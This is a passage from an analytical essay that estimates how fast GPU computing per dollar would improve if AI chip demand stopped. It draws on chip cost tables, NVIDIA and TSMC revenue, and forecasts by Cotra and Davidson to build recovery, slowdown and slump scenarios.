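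Memory bandwidth per dollar grew at similar rates in the gaming cards and in datacenter GPUs, by 7 percent a year and 5 to 8 percent a year respectively, before adjusting for inflation. Stacked memory let each datacenter GPU move data much faster, but it also made the GPU more expensive. For programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, the AI boom seems to have brought little extra speed per dollar.

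The ratio measures AI's effect only if, among other things, datacenter and gaming hardware would have improved at the same rate without AI. Epoch AI's 2023 data gives some support for this assumption. Ordinary FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning hardware and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. The 90 percent interval for the first figure runs from 1.6 to 2.9 years, so the two rates may well be equal. However, the two groups are not fully separate, because the machine-learning group includes gaming cards that researchers used. Its best value was a gaming card, AMD's RX 7900 XTX.

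AI also plainly affected gaming cards, so their growth isn't a clean measure of progress without AI. If tensor cores, higher margins and competition for wafers held the cards back, their growth without AI would have been higher than 22 percent, and the gap is too large. But AI revenue may also have paid for process nodes and research that gaming cards then used, in which case their growth without AI would have been lower and the gap is too small. The prices and transistor counts above are fairly direct evidence of the first effect. The second is harder to see because there are no gaming cards since 2017 without it to compare with.

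The control's own growth is more useful for the baseline than the gap. After inflation, that growth ranges from 13 percent a year for the best-value cards (from AMD's RX 480 to NVIDIA's RTX 5060) to 22 percent for the $700 to $800 cards, or 25 percent with the regression. On balance, this favours the lower half of the 20 to 30 percent range. AI probably caused some of the slowdown, so these figures don't justify lowering the range to 13 percent, but they do make 30 percent hard to defend for the years after 2016.

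## Turn the historical rate into a projection without AI

A projection needs a starting level as well as a growth rate. The right level depends on which world without AI the projection describes.

### Choose between two counterfactuals

In one such world, AI chips were never developed. NVIDIA never added tensor cores, TSMC never built factories for AI customers, and gamers, phone makers and laboratories remained the main buyers. In the other, AI demand stops now and nobody else places orders on that scale, but everything funded by the AI boom still exists.

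The first question is about the past, and the closest evidence comes from gaming cards sold since 2016. Someone planning for a halt in frontier training needs an answer to the second. Tensor cores, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, stacked memory and the factories that make this hardware already exist, so price-performance would stay at its present level and only its later growth is uncertain.

Confusing the two scenarios causes large errors. From 2016 to 2025, computing per dollar rose about 37-fold for AI chips and 5.8-fold for gaming cards. Starting from the gaming figure instead of the AI figure lowers the projection by a factor of 6.4, which would take 13 years to make up at 15 percent growth a year.

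The opposite error is to keep the present level and also carry the AI-era growth rate forward. Much of that growth came from matrix circuits and shorter number formats, which designers can introduce only once. Bitcoin mining chips ran out of such one-time design gains sooner. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the chips' speed per mm² rose 510-fold between 2012 and 2016, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307. Better design contributed the remaining factor of about 1.7, none of it in the last two years.

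Tensor cores can still improve along with the rest of the chip, since a chip with twice as many transistors has room for twice as many tensor cores. It is therefore reasonable to apply a growth rate measured on ordinary FP32 arithmetic to AI chips after a halt.

Companies could keep running their existing models after a halt in frontier training, so some AI demand might remain. Removing every AI order is the extreme case, and any remaining demand would raise the projection.

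### Slower and dearer transistors

Transistors per dollar did most of the work before 2016, so manufacturing costs matter most among the adjustments. *Defying Moore* gives estimates for five nodes, with 12 nm set to 1:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
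| Power per transistor | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

NVIDIA's gaming cards moved from 16 nm in May 2016 to a 5 nm-class process in October 2022. On these figures, the number of transistors per dollar of silicon rose about 13 percent a year between those dates. For the two pairs of cards from 2006–2016, the number of transistors per dollar of card price rose 25 to 28 percent a year. The step from 5 nm to 3 nm looks much worse, because it lowers the cost of a transistor by only 4 percent.

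That last figure may be too pessimistic. If yields are equal, cost per transistor should be the wafer price times the area per transistor. For 3 nm this gives 2.62 × 0.14 = 0.37, well below the 0.50 in the table, perhaps because the rows draw on two sources. With 0.37 instead of 0.50, the move from 5 to 3 nm cuts the cost per transistor by 21 percent.

Gaming cards also gained more transistors per dollar than wafer prices alone would imply. The number rose 3.5-fold from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 5070 Ti, while the table implies a 2.2-fold gain for silicon alone. The card price per mm² of die rose by only a third, from $1.48 to $1.98, although wafer prices doubled. Silicon is only part of the cost of a card, and the other parts did not double in price. This advantage shrinks as wafers become a larger share of the cost, and the memory shortage of 2026 has already reduced it.

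Price-performance grows slowly without a new process node. The RTX 4070 Ti of January 2023 and the RTX 5070 Ti of February 2025 use closely related processes, and FLOP/s per dollar rose by less than 8 percent a year from the first to the second, before adjusting for inflation.

Real AI programs gain less from a new node than peak figures suggest, because part of their running time depends on memory. *Defying Moore* models this by splitting the running time into three parts. For a typical language model, 64 percent is limited by arithmetic, 26 percent by memory bandwidth and 10 percent by delays. Going from 12 to 3 nm speeds up the arithmetic 14.5-fold, leaves bandwidth unchanged and shortens the delays by a factor of about 2.6:

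speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

A die of the same size costs 2.62 times as much at 3 nm, so speed per dollar of silicon rises by only 11 percent. The model holds bandwidth fixed because chipmakers can add faster memory on any node. Real chips also got faster memory, but buyers paid for it separately.

The longer-term outlook is no better. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models specialized chips over the next eight nodes, from 3 nm to A1.8 (nominally 0.18 nm). To match the performance gains designers came to expect, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. Few customers would pay that much, so in practice gains would shrink.

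All of this suggests that growth will be slower than the historical 25 percent. How much slower is uncertain, because a fall of 21 percent per node and a fall of 4 percent give very different projections over a decade.

### Die area and power

GPU dies are already close to the largest size a factory can print. Makers can exceed that limit by stacking layers of silicon. Yu and Wentzlaff found that a limited number of layers can run under liquid cooling, even though stacking multiplies the heat per unit of area. But extra layers, like larger dies, raise a chip's speed more than its price-performance.

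Power is a tighter constraint. According to the table above, a 3 nm die has about seven times as many transistors as a 12 nm die of the same size, and each transistor uses 43 percent as much power. The whole die would therefore draw about three times as much power at the same clock speed.

Energy efficiency has also been improving more slowly. FLOP/s per watt grew by 16 percent a year from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 5070 Ti, compared with 20 percent for the cheap AMD pair of 2008–2016 and 38 percent for NVIDIA's expensive pair. An RTX 5070 Ti running continuously for three years uses $946 of electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than its $749 launch price. For a buyer who runs GPUs this heavily, computing per dollar spent on hardware and electricity cannot grow much faster than computing per watt for long.

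This adjustment is small for purchase price alone, perhaps one percentage point a year. It should be larger in a projection of a datacenter's total costs.

### Who would still pay for research and new nodes

NVIDIA now gets nearly all of its revenue from AI buyers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, datacenter sales made up $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93 percent, up from 7 percent at the start of 2016. That share is probably still rising, since the company expects revenue of nearly $130 billion next quarter (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

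The remaining $8.2 billion comes from the Edge Computing segment, which covers everything outside the datacenter, including gaming cards. The segment grew 42 percent in a year (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

This segment alone could not support NVIDIA as it is today. At the 58.8 percent gross margin of fiscal 2017, it would generate $4.8 billion in gross profit a quarter, while NVIDIA's operating expenses are $9.2 billion. The company would have to cut those expenses roughly in half to break even.

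But the segment brings in $33 billion a year, nearly five times NVIDIA's total revenue in fiscal 2017. If the company spent 21 percent of that $33 billion on research, the same share of revenue as in fiscal 2017, its research budget would be about $7 billion, compared with $1.5 billion then. Some of the segment's customers surely use their cards for AI, and the memory shortage has inflated prices, so $7 billion is an upper estimate. Even half of that would exceed any research budget NVIDIA had before 2017.

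TSMC's revenue shows a similar pattern for the factories. High-performance computing made up 68 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21 percent, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Total revenue that quarter was about $46.7 billion. At that rate, phone chips bring in about $39 billion a year, roughly TSMC's total revenue in 2016 after adjusting for inflation. High-performance computing also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, which would keep selling without AI.

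These figures support the view that chip progress can continue without spending on AI. A gaming market of a few billion dollars a year was once enough to sustain good growth in GPU price-performance, and today's markets for games and phones are larger.

One argument for projecting slower progress without AI is that gamers never paid for the nodes they used, and each node now costs far more. TSMC plans to spend up to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, compared with about $10 billion in 2016, but most of the increase buys capacity for AI. The company is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, instead of the usual four or five. If cost were proportional to the number of factories, the usual pace would cost about $15 billion a year. TSMC's revenue outside high-performance computing is about $60 billion a year. At the 2016 ratio of investment to revenue, that would support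 about $20 billion of investment a year, enough to cover that cost.

So the remaining customers could probably afford new nodes, but it is less clear that they would want them. Phone makers pay for a new node because it makes phones faster or extends battery life, and they have less reason to pay if transistors stop getting cheaper. Yu and Wentzlaff expect slow adoption of new chips to keep old ones in use longer, which would also reduce sales.

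New process nodes are expensive at first, even for the manufacturer. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin to rising shipments of 2 nm chips. Without AI customers, TSMC would have fewer buyers willing to pay a new node's early prices.

A sudden stop would also do damage that would not have occurred in a world without AI chips. NVIDIA's supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, reached $390 billion in October 2026, or about twelve years of its non-datacenter revenue. NVIDIA would have to renegotiate or default on much of this, leaving its suppliers with idle factories and little reason to pay for the next node. Used AI chips would flood the market and compete with new ones.

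The remaining markets look large enough to support research spending at pre-AI levels, but spending would probably be lower for a few years after the shock. The cuts would take time to affect products, because TSMC already makes 2 nm chips in volume, gaming cards have yet to move beyond 5 nm-class processes, and engineers have already designed much of what would go on sale in the next two years.

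### Keep one-time price cuts out of the growth rate

A halt would probably make chips cheaper quite quickly. NVIDIA's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so production costs are 25.2 cents per dollar of sales. In fiscal 2017 they were 41.2 cents. Returning to the fiscal 2017 margin would cut prices by 39 percent and multiply computing per dollar by 41.2 / 25.2 = 1.63.

This one-time change is equivalent to 5 percent annual growth over ten years, but a trend fitted to the first three years after a halt would show 18 percent a year from this source alone. The size of the cut depends on competition. NVIDIA might keep its margin if no rival could offer a comparable chip, but used chips would still put pressure on its prices.

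In October 2026 the average gaming card sold for 41 percent above its list price. A projection that starts from those prices should include a further one-time gain in price-performance as prices fall back to list. This adjustment isn't needed if the projection starts from launch prices, which don't include the markup.

Idle factories would have a similar effect. If TSMC had spare capacity and no new node to pay for, it could sell wafers for little more than the cost of running the machines. Buyers would get cheap chips for several years, but slower progress later would offset some of that gain.

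### Cotra's assumption and Davidson's formula

Two well-known forecasts of AI progress needed a growth rate for computing per dollar, and they got it in different ways.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 draft report when it would become affordable to train AI that transforms the economy. As quoted by Epoch AI, she estimated that price-performance had doubled about every 3 to 4 years from roughly 2008 to 2018, but assumed it would double every 2.5 years from around 2025. Over a decade, her historical estimate gives a 6- to 10-fold improvement, while her assumption gives a 16-fold improvement.

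The assumed rate, which she described as slower than Moore's law (computing power doubling every one to two years) and faster than the recent past, looks like a compromise between the two. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, she spent relatively little time on price-performance. Epoch AI later found that her figure agreed well with its own 2.46 years, but that is the rate for all cards, and its rate for the best card of each month is closer to Cotra's reading of the past. Her reading of the past is therefore a better guide for a baseline without AI than the 2.5 years, which she assumed rather than measured.

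Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, made the growth rate depend on research spending. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fitted a model to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar:

**FLOP per dollar after *t* years ÷ FLOP per dollar now = (cumulative spending after *t* years ÷ cumulative spending now)^5**

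Cumulative spending is everything the industry has ever spent on hardware research. It had recently been growing by about 5 percent a year, and FLOP per dollar would grow five times as fast, or 25 percent a year. These are continuous rates, so the equivalent annual growth is 28 percent, which is within the historical range.

Davidson used the formula to estimate what happens when AI raises spending, but it works equally well for a cut. If cumulative spending grows by 5 percent a year, annual spending is one twentieth of the total. Suppose it drops to a fraction *c* of its old path and then grows by 5 percent a year again. After *t* years, cumulative spending has multiplied by

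1 + *c* × (e^(0.05*t*) − 1)

With half the old spending, the result after ten years is 1 + 0.5 × 0.649 = 1.32. Raising this to the fifth power gives a factor of 4.1 in FLOP per dollar.

| Annual research spending after the halt | Cumulative spending after ten years | FLOP per dollar after ten years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the old path | × 1.65 | × 12.2 | 28% |
| Drops by a quarter, then grows 5% a year | × 1.49 | × 7.3 | 22% |
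| Drops by half, then grows 5% a year | × 1.32 | × 4.1 | 15% |
| Drops by half and stays there | × 1.25 | × 3.1 | 12% |
| Drops by three quarters, then grows 5% a year | × 1.16 | × 2.1 | 8% |

A cut in research spending should be measured from the path spending followed before the AI boom, since spending has risen above that path. Davidson guessed that annual spending would grow by 17 percent a year once investors recognized AI's potential. After three years of that growth, spending would have to fall by 30 percent to return to the old path. If chip companies then cut research by a third, spending would be roughly back to normal, and FLOP per dollar would grow by about a quarter each year.

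The exponent of 5 is the weakest part of the formula. Spending and price-performance both rose fairly smoothly for decades, and any two smooth trends give a steady ratio whether or not one causes the other. The formula is also valid only if the ratio holds in future, which is doubtful if Yu and Wentzlaff are right about the coming nodes. And it gives all research money the same weight, although cutting NVIDIA's software teams would affect FLOP per dollar less than cutting the development of lithography machines.

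*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated annual growth in effective compute. That measure combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, and it grew during an AI boom, so their error is weak evidence of how hardware would improve without one.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below assume that AI demand stops now. Each starts with a growth rate that assumes research spending stays on its old path, then reduces spending using Davidson's method. Keeping his exponent of 5 would give every scenario the same starting rate of 28 percent, so each scenario instead uses an exponent of ln(1 + *g*) / 0.05, where *g* is its own starting rate. A starting rate of 25 percent gives an exponent of 4.5, close to Davidson's.

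**Recovery.** Growth returns to 25 percent, the best estimate for 2006–2016. New nodes keep cutting the cost of a transistor, and sales of phones, PCs and games pay for them. The projection excludes the historical upper end of 30 percent because data on gaming cards since 2016 make it hard to defend.

The **slowdown** scenario starts at 20 percent a year, the lower end of the historical range, because transistors are getting cheaper more slowly. Research spending falls a quarter below the old path, and cumulative spending grows by a factor of 1.49 in ten years. With an exponent of 3.65, computing per dollar rises by a factor of a little over 4, or about 15 percent a year.

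**Slump.** This scenario starts with price-performance growing 15 percent a year, which matches the street-price estimate for 2011–2016 and allows for process nodes that save little money. Spending falls to half its old path, which reduces growth to about 8 percent a year, close to the rate for gaming cards while they stayed on one process.

| Scenario | Annual growth after inflation | Multiple after ten years | Years to tenfold | Multiple with a one-time price cut | Years to tenfold with the cut |
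|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 25% | 9.3 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Slowdown | 15% | 4.0 | 16 | 6.6 | 13 |
| Slump | 8% | 2.2 | 30 | 3.5 | 24 |

The last two columns assume that NVIDIA's margin returns to its fiscal 2017 level. The table holds each growth rate constant, which makes the slump projection slightly too pessimistic. In the formula, growth picks up as spending recovers, so the tenfold gain without a price cut would take about 25 years.

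The slowdown is the most plausible of the three scenarios. Its 15 percent rate is within the 13 to 22 percent that gaming cards achieved after 2016. The recovery would require transistors to start getting cheaper again, and the slump would require both poor process nodes and a lasting loss of funding.

To find out which assumption matters most, change one at a time and leave the rest of the slowdown scenario as it is:

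| Assumption | Low value | Ten-year multiple | High value | Ten-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Half the old path | 2.8 | On the old path | 6.2 |
| Growth rate with full spending | 15% | 3.0 | 25% | 5.9 |
| One-time price cut | None | 4.2 | 39% | 6.9 |

Research spending changes the ten-year result most, by a factor of 2.2, followed by the growth rate at 1.9. This order depends on the range chosen for each assumption, and nobody has good data on how far spending would fall. Over five years the price cut matters most, because it still multiplies computing per dollar by 1.63, while the difference between half and full research spending shrinks to a factor of about 1.5. For a planner concerned with the first few years of a halt, profit margins and used chips are therefore the most important things to examine. In the second decade, the cost of new nodes and the willingness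 of phone and PC buyers to pay for them matter far more.
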